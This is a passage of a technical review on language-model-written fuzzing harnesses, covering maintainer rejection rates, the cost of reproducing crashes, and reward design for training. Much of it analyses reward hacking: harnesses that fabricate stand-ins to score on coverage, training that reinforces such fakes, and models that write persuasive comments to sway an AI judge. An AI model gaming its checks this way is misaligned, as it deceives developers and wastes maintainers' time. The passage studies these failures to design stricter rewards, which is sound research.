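If maintainers later rejected all 11 unresolved reports, the rejection rate would rise to 13 of 42, or 31%. That is unlikely given the results so far, but the final rate could be anywhere between 4.8% and 31%. All 11 came from the projects without a prior arrangement, where maintainers had resolved only 7 of 18 reports. In the other group, maintainers had resolved all 24 reports and rejected 2, or 8.3%. The samples are small, and even the 6.5% rejection rate among resolved reports is compatible with a long-run rate of around 20%.

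Both rejected reports concerned heap overflows. One was in the networking library mongoose, in a function that steps through a message's properties. The other was in a message parser in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux. The model had classified both harnesses as correct, so its triage can still fail on crashes that look serious.

The rejection rate also excludes the 44 crashes that QuartetFuzz attributed to the harness. Sheng and colleagues count all 44 as false positives that they prevented. They don't report an independent check of those attributions, so some of the crashes may have come from real bugs that stopped causing crashes after the system repaired the harness.

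A later deployment had a higher rejection rate. FuzzingBrain reports that the team generated 472 harnesses in two weeks for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and its dependencies. The team discarded 52 candidate vulnerabilities in its own review and reported 30. Maintainers had confirmed or fixed 16 of those and rejected 3 as false positives, so 16% of the 19 resolved reports were wrong. Again, nobody outside the team appears to have checked the 52 it discarded.

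### The cost to maintainers

A generator can produce a report for a few dollars, but a maintainer has to spend expert time investigating it even if it is false. FuzzingBrain describes this work as reading the stack trace, recreating the crash conditions, and following the source code until it is clear that there is no vulnerability. A fault in the harness often causes an error inside the library, so the maintainer can't dismiss the report at a glance.

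The lower the precision, the more false reports maintainers have to read for each real bug. At 2.7%, they would read about 36 false reports per real bug. At CKGFuzzer's 35%, they would read about two, and at PromeFuzz's 89.7%, roughly one for every nine real bugs.

Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the main concern in the replies was false reports from earlier tools. The published percentages probably refer to all 50 projects, which would mean that 29 never replied, 12 were receptive, 5 refused, and 4 gave some other answer. The number of receptive projects would then match the 12 in the first row of the table above, although the sponsor had requested some of those.

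Silence is hard to interpret because maintainers may be busy or no longer work on the project. But the replies suggest that one team's false reports can make maintainers less willing to read another team's real ones. A researcher who judges a generator only by the number of bugs it finds will miss this harm. Amusuo and colleagues expect bug-bounty programmes to receive more false reports as generators spread, and suggest the programmes may need to ask for stronger proof.

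### Reproducing the crash in the complete program

The strongest proof of a real bug is an input that crashes the complete program. Amusuo and colleagues propose building the program, generating an input for its normal entry point, and checking that this input triggers the crash. A maintainer can then reproduce the crash by running the program on that input. The harness can't be at fault because it isn't involved, and nobody needs to argue about whether callers check the value.

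The new crash has to have the same cause as the old one. Two different errors can occur in the same function, so matching the top of the stack trace is not enough. It would also help to confirm that fixing the suspected fault stops both crashes.

A library may have no single complete program to test. A crash in FlatBuffers' `GetRoot` won't occur in flatc, which verifies the buffer first, but it might occur in another program. A second harness that calls only public functions, as in the public-harness test, is a reasonable substitute. FuzzingBrain gives the example of `png_handle_IHDR`, an internal function in libpng that processes the header of a PNG image. A harness can crash it by calling it directly, but the crash doesn't count if no actual PNG file can put the library in the same state. FuzzingBrain warns that maintainers usually close reports that nobody can reproduce through public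 functions.

Failure to reproduce a crash is weaker evidence than success, because the search may have missed an input that triggers it. Bottom-up fuzzing is useful because random inputs at the entry point rarely reach deep code, and reproduction faces the same difficulty. The generator has to find a file that passes every earlier check and still contains the values that cause the crash. Unlike ordinary fuzzing, though, it starts with the crash's location and the approximate values that cause it.

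Amusuo and colleagues don't estimate what reproducing crashes would cost. The nearest figure comes from Sheng and colleagues, who spent about $500 generating better inputs for their 14 harnesses, or roughly $36 per harness. They were looking for new bugs, not reproducing known crashes, and the figure covers only language model costs. Even so, it suggests that reproduction could cost hundreds of times as much as the 5.6 cents per harness that Amusuo and colleagues paid for the validation agent.

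A generator could lose fewer real bugs by using the agent's verdicts to decide which crashes to try to reproduce first, instead of discarding those the agent calls infeasible. A real bug that the agent wrongly called infeasible would then wait longer but stay in the queue. Amusuo and colleagues found that even conflicting analyses contained evidence that would help a person debug the crash. The generator could send maintainers only the crashes it had reproduced and keep the rest, with their harnesses, for a later attempt.

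## Why coverage and crash counts are weak rewards, and what stricter rewards measure

Checks before and after fuzzing can remove a bad harness once a model has written it. The score that a system uses to choose, revise or train on harnesses acts earlier, because it influences which harnesses the model writes. Coverage and crash counts are proxy rewards, measurable scores that stand in for the real aim, here finding real vulnerabilities. The argument against relying on them has three premises and a conclusion:

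1. A harness can raise its score without becoming more likely to find a bug.
2. Raising the score this way is often easier for a model than writing a correct harness.
3. The system keeps, revises or trains on harnesses according to their scores.
4. The system therefore comes to favour harnesses that score well without finding bugs.

### Which parts of the argument have evidence

There is direct evidence that a harness can score well without testing anything. The fabricated definitions that Yang and colleagues counted passed every check except the one designed to catch them. Likewise, a harness that caps a length at 32 bytes can fully cover a function and still be unable to trigger its overflow.

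A harness that uses a stand-in should be easier to write than a correct one, but this is uncertain. A stand-in requires no knowledge of the library, while a genuine call may require several objects that the model has to learn how to create. Models also differ a lot. With richer context, DeepSeek V3.2 still fabricated often when it failed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never fabricated. Nobody appears to have measured how many attempts each kind of harness takes.

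In an experiment on a related task, an agent switched to an easier measure. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) had a coding agent write input generators for seven Java libraries, which are programs that turn random choices into structured inputs. They told the agent to maximise branch coverage and, in one configuration, also told it how often its inputs had satisfied the conditions that control the most code. For Google's Closure compiler, which processes JavaScript, this feedback showed no coverage of the most important conditions. The agent then made its generated JavaScript programs shorter and simpler so that more of them would compile. Coverage fell in three of the five runs.

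Generators clearly do select on the score, since they reject harnesses that don't raise coverage and send coverage feedback to the model. Whether this favours gamed harnesses depends on how often each kind passes. If a fraction $g$ of a model's attempts game the checks, and these pass with probability $p_g$ while honest attempts pass with probability $p_h$, the gamed share of the accepted harnesses is

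$$\frac{g\,p_g}{g\,p_g+(1-g)\,p_h}.$$

Suppose that 10% of attempts are gamed and 90% of these pass, while only 40% of honest attempts pass because the rest either crash or fail to compile. Gamed attempts then make up 20% of the attempts that pass, double their original share. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, the share would stay at 10%.

Those rates are invented, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek produced fewer genuine harnesses under this kind of selection, apparently because the system made no further attempts once it had accepted a fake.

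### Training on the score

Training would repeat the selection many times. In a simple version, the developers retrain the model after each round so that its next attempts resemble the ones that passed. If the pass rates above stayed the same, the gamed share of attempts would rise from 10% to 20%, 36%, 56%, 74% and 87% over five rounds. But the model might also learn to write better honest harnesses, which would slow or stop the rise.

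At least one model, RLDriver, has had this kind of training. Its developers trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to write harnesses for ten C and C++ libraries, including cJSON, curl and zlib, and the result is publicly available on Hugging Face. The model card lists four reward tasks: coverage, alignment, throughput and stateful API interaction. It doesn't define them or give any results, and there seems to be no published evaluation.

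The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

The model becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to produce those with a negative one. Suppose a function is so hard that seven of eight harnesses fail and earn 0, while the eighth is a fake that passes and earns 1. The fake's advantage is about 2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. Training reinforces only the fake, even if some of the others failed only because of a missing header. Training on hard functions would therefore teach the model to fabricate harnesses, unless a better check gave the fake a reward of 0.

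If "throughput" means inputs per second, as it usually does in fuzzing, it could make this worse, because a stand-in that does almost nothing runs very fast. More generally, a faster generator can cover less code. In Vikram and Padhye's results for BCEL, a library that reads Java class files, the agent's generators ran at about 590 inputs per second and the human-written one at about 92, but the agent's covered 54% fewer branches. The human-written generator was slow because it used the library to build proper class files. RLDriver's reward for stateful interaction might discourage stand-ins, since they usually have no state.

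Other models have trained on coverage but write only inputs, so they cannot change the harness. *R1-Fuzz* (2025) describes a small model that learns to write text inputs, with a reward based on distance. *Fuzzing JavaScript Interpreters with Coverage-Guided Reinforcement Learning for LLM-Based Mutation* (2024) describes CovRL-Fuzz, which uses a formula from text search to calculate an extra reward for reaching rarely covered code.

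No one appears to have trained a harness-writing model on coverage and counted how often it gamed coverage before and after. The claim that such training teaches a model to game coverage is therefore an inference from how the training works and from what models without that training already do.

### Four harnesses and three scores

This example uses invented numbers to show how the common scores rank four harnesses with the same target function. Each harness runs for up to ten minutes, and the fuzzer stops at the first crash, as libFuzzer normally does.

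| Harness | What it does | Branches covered | Crashes | Survives the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Uses the library correctly and finds nothing | 400 | 0 | Yes |
| Cast | Treats random bytes as one of the library's structures | 60 | 1 | No |
| Stub | Sets up the library, then calls a stand-in for the target | 320 | 0 | Yes |
| Bug-finding | Uses the library correctly and triggers a real bug after five seconds | 150 | 1 | No |

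Someone looking for vulnerabilities would put the bug-finding harness first and the quiet one second, and would throw the other two away.

Branch coverage ranks the quiet harness first and the stub second. The bug-finding harness ranks third because its crash ended the run before the fuzzer could explore much code.

The cast and bug-finding harnesses tie for the most crashes. If the system restarted the fuzzer after each crash and added up the results, the cast harness would probably have the most, since garbage pointers can fail in several places. Crash counts can mislead even when every crash is real. Loose and colleagues recorded 14 crashes, all from three genuine bugs, two of which accounted for 12 of the crashes.

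A rule that rejects any harness that crashes in the first minute keeps the quiet harness and the stub. It discards the cast harness, as intended, but also the only harness that found a bug.

Adding the scores together doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a system uses

$$\text{score}=\text{branches}+w\cdot\text{crashes}.$$

The bug-finding harness beats the quiet one only if $w$ is above 250. But the cast harness beats the stub above 260 and the quiet harness above 340. The bug-finding harness therefore ranks first and the quiet one second, as desired, only when $w$ is between 250 and 340, and that range would be different for another library. Target-function coverage would expose the stub, which scores zero on it. To separate the cast harness from the bug-finding one, someone has to work out what caused each crash.

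### Real bugs lost to the early-crash rule

Real finds like the one in this example are also lost in practice. PromptFuzz discards a program if a sanitizer reports an error during its trial runs, even if the error is inside the library. Lyu and colleagues chose this rule because API misuse can also cause errors there. But of the 140 discarded programs they examined, the only one without API misuse had exposed a real bug in libpcap, confirmed by its developers, in which `pcap_create` and `pcap_close` don't match and leave a file open.

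PromptFuzz also missed two of the five bugs that Hopper found in the same experiment. It had written suitable code for both, but the trial runs eliminated the code for one.

Losing one real bug while discarding 139 faulty programs is reasonable for a filter meant to spare people from reading crash reports. In training, though, the same rule would lower the reward for finding an easy bug as much as for misusing the library. It would also reward a harness for hiding failures. In Java, the fuzzer reports exceptions that the harness doesn't catch, so a harness could catch every exception and cover the whole target function without the fuzzer reporting anything. Loose and colleagues name this as one of the main difficulties in generating Java harnesses.

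Newer systems still filter on crashes. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) presents MetaFOE, which extends existing harnesses with checks that compare a library's results on related inputs. About half of its candidates were valid. Of the candidates discarded at the run-time stage, 98.7% had caused excessive crashes, and the rest had covered too little code. A threshold for excessive crashes is less strict than rejecting a harness after one crash, but a harness that exposes a shallow bug could still exceed it if many inputs trigger the bug.

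### The case for coverage feedback

Coverage is still worth using mainly because real bugs are rare. Suppose the reward counts only real bugs, and one harness in a hundred finds one during a training run. The chance that a group of eight harnesses finds none is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Coverage almost always differs between two harnesses, which gives a model or a developer something to improve.

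PromptFuzz shows how a system can use coverage with less risk of gaming. It uses coverage to decide which library functions to request next. For each function $i$, it calculates an "energy", and functions with more energy are more likely to appear in later prompts:

$$\operatorname{energy}(i)=\frac{1-\operatorname{cov}(i)}{(1+\operatorname{seed}(i))(1+\operatorname{prompt}(i))}.$$

Here $\operatorname{cov}(i)$ is the share of branches covered in the function and the code it calls, $\operatorname{seed}(i)$ is the number of accepted programs that call it, and $\operatorname{prompt}(i)$ is the number of prompts that have included it. (The published formula has an adjustable exponent, which Lyu and colleagues set to 1.) A function that no prompt has included has an energy of 1. If three accepted programs call a function, four prompts have included it, and half its branches are covered, its energy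 is $0.5/(4\times5)=0.025$. A stand-in would leave the real function's coverage at zero, so the function wouldn't look well tested, but its energy would still fall as more prompts included it.

When PromptFuzz chooses an accepted program to build on, it scores each candidate by multiplying one plus the number of new branches by the size of the largest group of library calls that share data. A program with three connected calls and ten new branches scores 33, while one that reaches the same branches through unrelated calls scores 11. This makes it harder to raise the score by adding unrelated utility functions.

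PromptFuzz also checks that every library call on a program's main path has run. This would catch a harness that returns before reaching its target. Lyu and colleagues examined 140 programs that this check had removed and found faulty library use in 108. The other 32 were probably fine, but the fuzzer hadn't found a suitable input in time.

To measure the benefit of coverage guidance, Lyu and colleagues compared it with choosing functions at random, using the same $5 budget for each. Guided prompts reached more branches in 11 of 14 libraries. This is good evidence that coverage feedback increases coverage, but the comparison didn't count bugs. The results for whole systems, each with 24 hours of fuzzing, are more informative:

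| System | Branch coverage | Valid bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 40.1% | 30 |
| Existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses | 24.9% | 0 |
| Hopper | 24.5% | 5 |

The system with the most coverage found by far the most bugs. But Hopper found five bugs and the OSS-Fuzz harnesses found none, even though their coverage was almost the same. Years of fuzzing with the OSS-Fuzz harnesses had probably already exposed most of the bugs they could find. Coverage can't reflect this, because a branch counts the same however many times earlier fuzzing has tested it.

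PromptFuzz also found many of the 30 bugs by replacing constants in the generated programs with values from the fuzzer, not just by reaching new code. Longer runs found three more bugs, and 15 of the 33 needed such a replacement. In libvpx and libaom, for example, every crash depended on an unusual combination of flags or settings.

More recent work suggests that coverage guidance matters less when a capable agent writes the input generator. Vikram and Padhye ran each generator both with a fuzzer that used coverage to choose inputs and with purely random choices. Guidance increased the branch coverage of human-written generators by 40% on average, with significant improvements for all seven libraries. For generators written by the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, the average effect was between −0.1% and 2.0%, depending on the configuration, and was never significant. With only five repetitions,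 the study could easily have missed small effects, but it would probably have detected one as large as 40%.

For bzip2 compression, the human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to discover the file format through coverage. The agent had read the source code, and its generator produced the correct structure from the start.

Giving the agent coverage feedback improved coverage over the first version in 74% of runs, with median gains of 11% and 12% in the two configurations that received it. For bzip2, one revision raised coverage by 88%. But an agent without the detailed feedback reached similar coverage overall, so the feedback seems to have helped mainly with weak first drafts. The study didn't count bugs either.

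Loose and colleagues use coverage to diagnose gaps in what a harness runs. Their agent reads the code that didn't run and decides whether the harness could reach it. If the code is unreachable, such as defensive code that no input can trigger, the agent can stop, whereas a fixed coverage target would push the model to keep making changes.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, which surveys more than 50 papers, similarly advises developers to use the result of running the code as the main reward and to add coverage where exploration matters. That works well for systems that generate inputs, because a crash in a fixed, correct harness is strong evidence of a bug. When the model writes the harness, running the code isn't enough to tell a bug in the target from a mistake in the harness, so the main reward has to be stricter than a crash.

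### Planted bugs

One way to get a stricter reward is to plant bugs in the library and count how many the harness detects. Mutation analysis does this by making many small changes to the source code, called mutants. If a harness detects $K$ of $M$ mutants, and $E$ of them don't change the program's behaviour at all, its score is

$$\frac{K}{M-E}.$$

Suppose that the developers of the `read_tag` function fix its overflow by rejecting any length above 64. Someone then makes four changes to the fixed version and tests two harnesses, one that passes on the whole input and one that caps it at 32 bytes:

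| Planted change | Harness without a cap | Harness with a 32-byte cap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the new length check | Detects the overflow | Misses it |
| Change `len > 64` to `len > 65` | Detects the overflow at 65 bytes | Misses it |
| Return 0 instead of −1 for an empty input | Misses it | Misses it |
| Change `len > 64` to `len >= 65` | Nothing to detect | Nothing to detect |

The harness without a cap scores 2 out of 3, and the capped one scores zero. Line coverage would reveal the cap less clearly. Both harnesses miss the wrong return value because it causes no memory error. A harness that also checked the result would catch it.

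A crash should count only if it doesn't occur in the unmodified library. Otherwise, the cast harness from the earlier example would get a perfect score by crashing on every mutant. But disqualifying any harness that crashes on the unmodified library would bring back the early-crash problem, because the bug-finding harness would score zero. It is safer to ignore that crash and count only new ones, although an easy real bug may still stop the run before the fuzzer reaches the planted one.

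Planted bugs are plentiful, and their locations are known. Their main weakness is that they may not resemble real ones. A vulnerability that depends on calling three functions in a particular order is hard to imitate by changing one comparison, so a model could get better at finding small local errors without improving at finding deeper ones. The model also must not see the altered source, or it could write a harness for the planted bug alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research on C and C++, lists three studies that used LAVA-M, a set of programs with injected bugs, so fuzzing researchers already know this kind of scoring.

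Testing a harness on 20 mutants for ten minutes each takes more than three hours of processor time. At that rate, one training pass over 1,000 functions with eight attempts each would take about three processor-years. Building several planted bugs into one copy of the library would reduce this, as long as the system could tell which bug the harness had triggered.

### Known bugs and patched versions

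Using real bugs that developers have already fixed avoids the problem of unrealistic mutants. A harness generator could work on the version of a library from before the fix and earn a reward when a canary like Magma's detected that its harness had triggered the bug.

Lyu and colleagues checked PromptFuzz against 22 bugs that Hopper had found, five from their own experiment and 17 from Hopper's paper, and reported that it could detect 18. For the 17, however, they counted a bug as detectable if the relevant code pattern appeared in one of PromptFuzz's harnesses. This test is too generous. For the other five bugs, four of the patterns were in the final harnesses, but fuzzing found only three of the bugs because it never produced the input that would trigger the fourth. A reward should therefore depend on whether running the harness triggers the bug.

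Known bugs are limited in number and publicly documented. A model's training data may include the fix, the discussion and sometimes a test case, so the model may recall the bug instead of testing for it. Known bugs also reflect what people have managed to find so far, so a model trained only on them might get better at finding the same kinds.

A patch makes it possible to check a crash automatically. The system runs the same test on the vulnerable version $V$ and the patched version $V'$, and gives credit only if

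$$\operatorname{crash}(V)\ \wedge\ \neg\operatorname{crash}(V').$$

CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities, gives credit only for a crash that occurs on the vulnerable version and not on the patched one. This rule would remove many spurious crashes from model-written harnesses. A harness that leaks its own memory or frees something twice will do so on both versions and get no credit. A harness that calls a stand-in instead of the real code will also behave the same on both.

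*HarnessLLM* (2025) applies the same principle in training, though to general test harnesses, which check a program's answers, rather than fuzzing harnesses. It rewards a harness that fails on a buggy program and passes on a correct one. If the harness misses the bug but its inputs are valid and make the two programs give different answers, the model still gets 0.1. In that case the inputs expose the bug, and only the check on the result is missing. This partial reward gives the model more frequent feedback than an all-or-nothing score and, unlike coverage, still requires the bug to have an effect.

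The patch comparison can wrongly accept or reject an input. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, points out that if a patch is incomplete, a correct input still crashes the patched program, so the system rejects it. The two versions may also differ in ways unrelated to the bug, and those differences can change the result.

Xiaomi's team therefore used a different reward when it trained agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. An agent got credit only if its crash matched the original sanitizer report on both the type of error, such as a heap buffer overflow, and the first function in the stack trace that belongs to the project. Comparing these two fields was a simple text match, so it took very little compute and always gave the same result for the same crash.

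That reward suits the task because the agents receive a finished harness and write only the input. If the model also wrote the harness, it could call the faulty function directly with an invalid argument and trigger the right type of error in the right place. For example, a harness that passed a short random buffer to LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane` could cause a crash that matches the report of a genuine overflow there without reproducing the vulnerability.

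A patch comparison can fail in the same way. Suppose the developers fix a bug by adding a length check to an internal function. A harness that calls this function with a length no real caller could pass will crash the old version but not the new one. Known-bug rewards therefore work best when the harness has to use public functions. Even then, the harness must follow the library's rules, because a patch may also add protection against API misuse.

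### Rewards for bugs that nobody knows about

Planted and known bugs can be used to test whether a model is good at writing harnesses, but not to reward it for finding new bugs. Rewarding the model when a crash can be reproduced from an entry point does allow this, because it requires no earlier knowledge of the bug. But deep bugs are hard to reproduce this way, so a harness that exposed one could score zero while a harness for a shallow bug scored well. Over many rounds of training, the model might stop trying to test deep code.

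A language model can judge a new crash with much less effort, but Xiaomi's team rejected this option for training because the judge gave different verdicts on the same input in different runs. Under GRPO, two identical harnesses could receive different rewards, and the model being trained would learn from the noise. A consistent bias would be worse. If the judge tended to accept claims in the harness's comments, such as a claim that the documentation allows any length, training could teach the model to write persuasive comments. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists reward hacking and drift as common problems with rewards that come from a trained model.

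Confirmation by a maintainer is closest to what developers of these systems want, but it is impractical as a training reward. If a training run produced 8,000 harnesses and 5% of them crashed, maintainers would receive 400 reports, most of them probably false. Many maintainers would never answer, as Sheng and colleagues found, so the training system would need a rule for scoring unanswered reports. Scoring them as zero would penalise good harnesses for projects without active maintainers, and excluding them would bias training towards busy, well-funded projects.

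No study has compared all these rewards on the same harnesses. The table combines the few published costs with rough judgements:

| Reward | Cost and delay | Can credit unknown bugs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-function coverage | Low; minutes | No | Ignores the values that trigger bugs |
| Planted bugs | Hours of processor time for each harness | No | Bugs may be unrealistic |
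| Known bugs with canaries | Minutes to hours, after people have prepared each bug | No | Model may remember the bug |
| Crash disappears after the patch | Two builds and two runs | No | Incomplete or unrelated changes; impossible arguments |
| Reproduction from an entry point | Perhaps tens of dollars per harness | Yes | Misses bugs that are hard to reach |
| Language model as judge | A few cents per harness; minutes | Yes | Unstable, and a trained model may learn to persuade it |
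| Maintainer confirmation | Expert time; days to months, or no answer | Yes | Too slow and scarce; burdens volunteers |

Most rewards that are fast enough for training can't detect new bugs, and the most trustworthy ones are too slow. A developer could train on planted and known bugs, then use reproduction and maintainers' decisions on a much smaller number of harnesses to check whether the training worked.

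### Combining coverage with a stricter reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises against weighted sums in which a high proxy score can make up for a failed check. It recommends giving the proxy reward only when the more reliable check succeeds. For a harness, such a reward might be

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the target never runs or the harness causes a spurious crash,}\\ B+0.1\,c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

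$B$ is 1 if the harness triggers a bug that the system can verify, such as a planted one, and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the share of the target function's branches that ran.

Suppose the quiet harness covers 80% of its target's branches and the bug-finding one covers 40% before it crashes. Their rewards are 0.08 and 1.04. The stub and the cast harness both get zero. Coverage still distinguishes between two correct harnesses that find no bugs, but even full coverage is worth less than finding a bug.

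This reward has weaknesses too. It requires the system to identify spurious crashes, so a crash that it can't classify should probably receive no reward or penalty until someone has resolved it. A harness that caps inputs at 32 bytes can still earn the full 0.1 for coverage. Planting bugs that need longer inputs would discourage the cap, because a capped harness would miss the much larger reward for finding them.

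The survey also suggests reporting how well the proxy and the stricter measure agree, and whether that agreement weakens during training. For a harness generator, this would mean periodically testing a sample of harnesses on planted bugs that are not used in the reward. If coverage kept rising but the harnesses found no more of these bugs, the developers would have good reason to suspect that the model was learning to game coverage.
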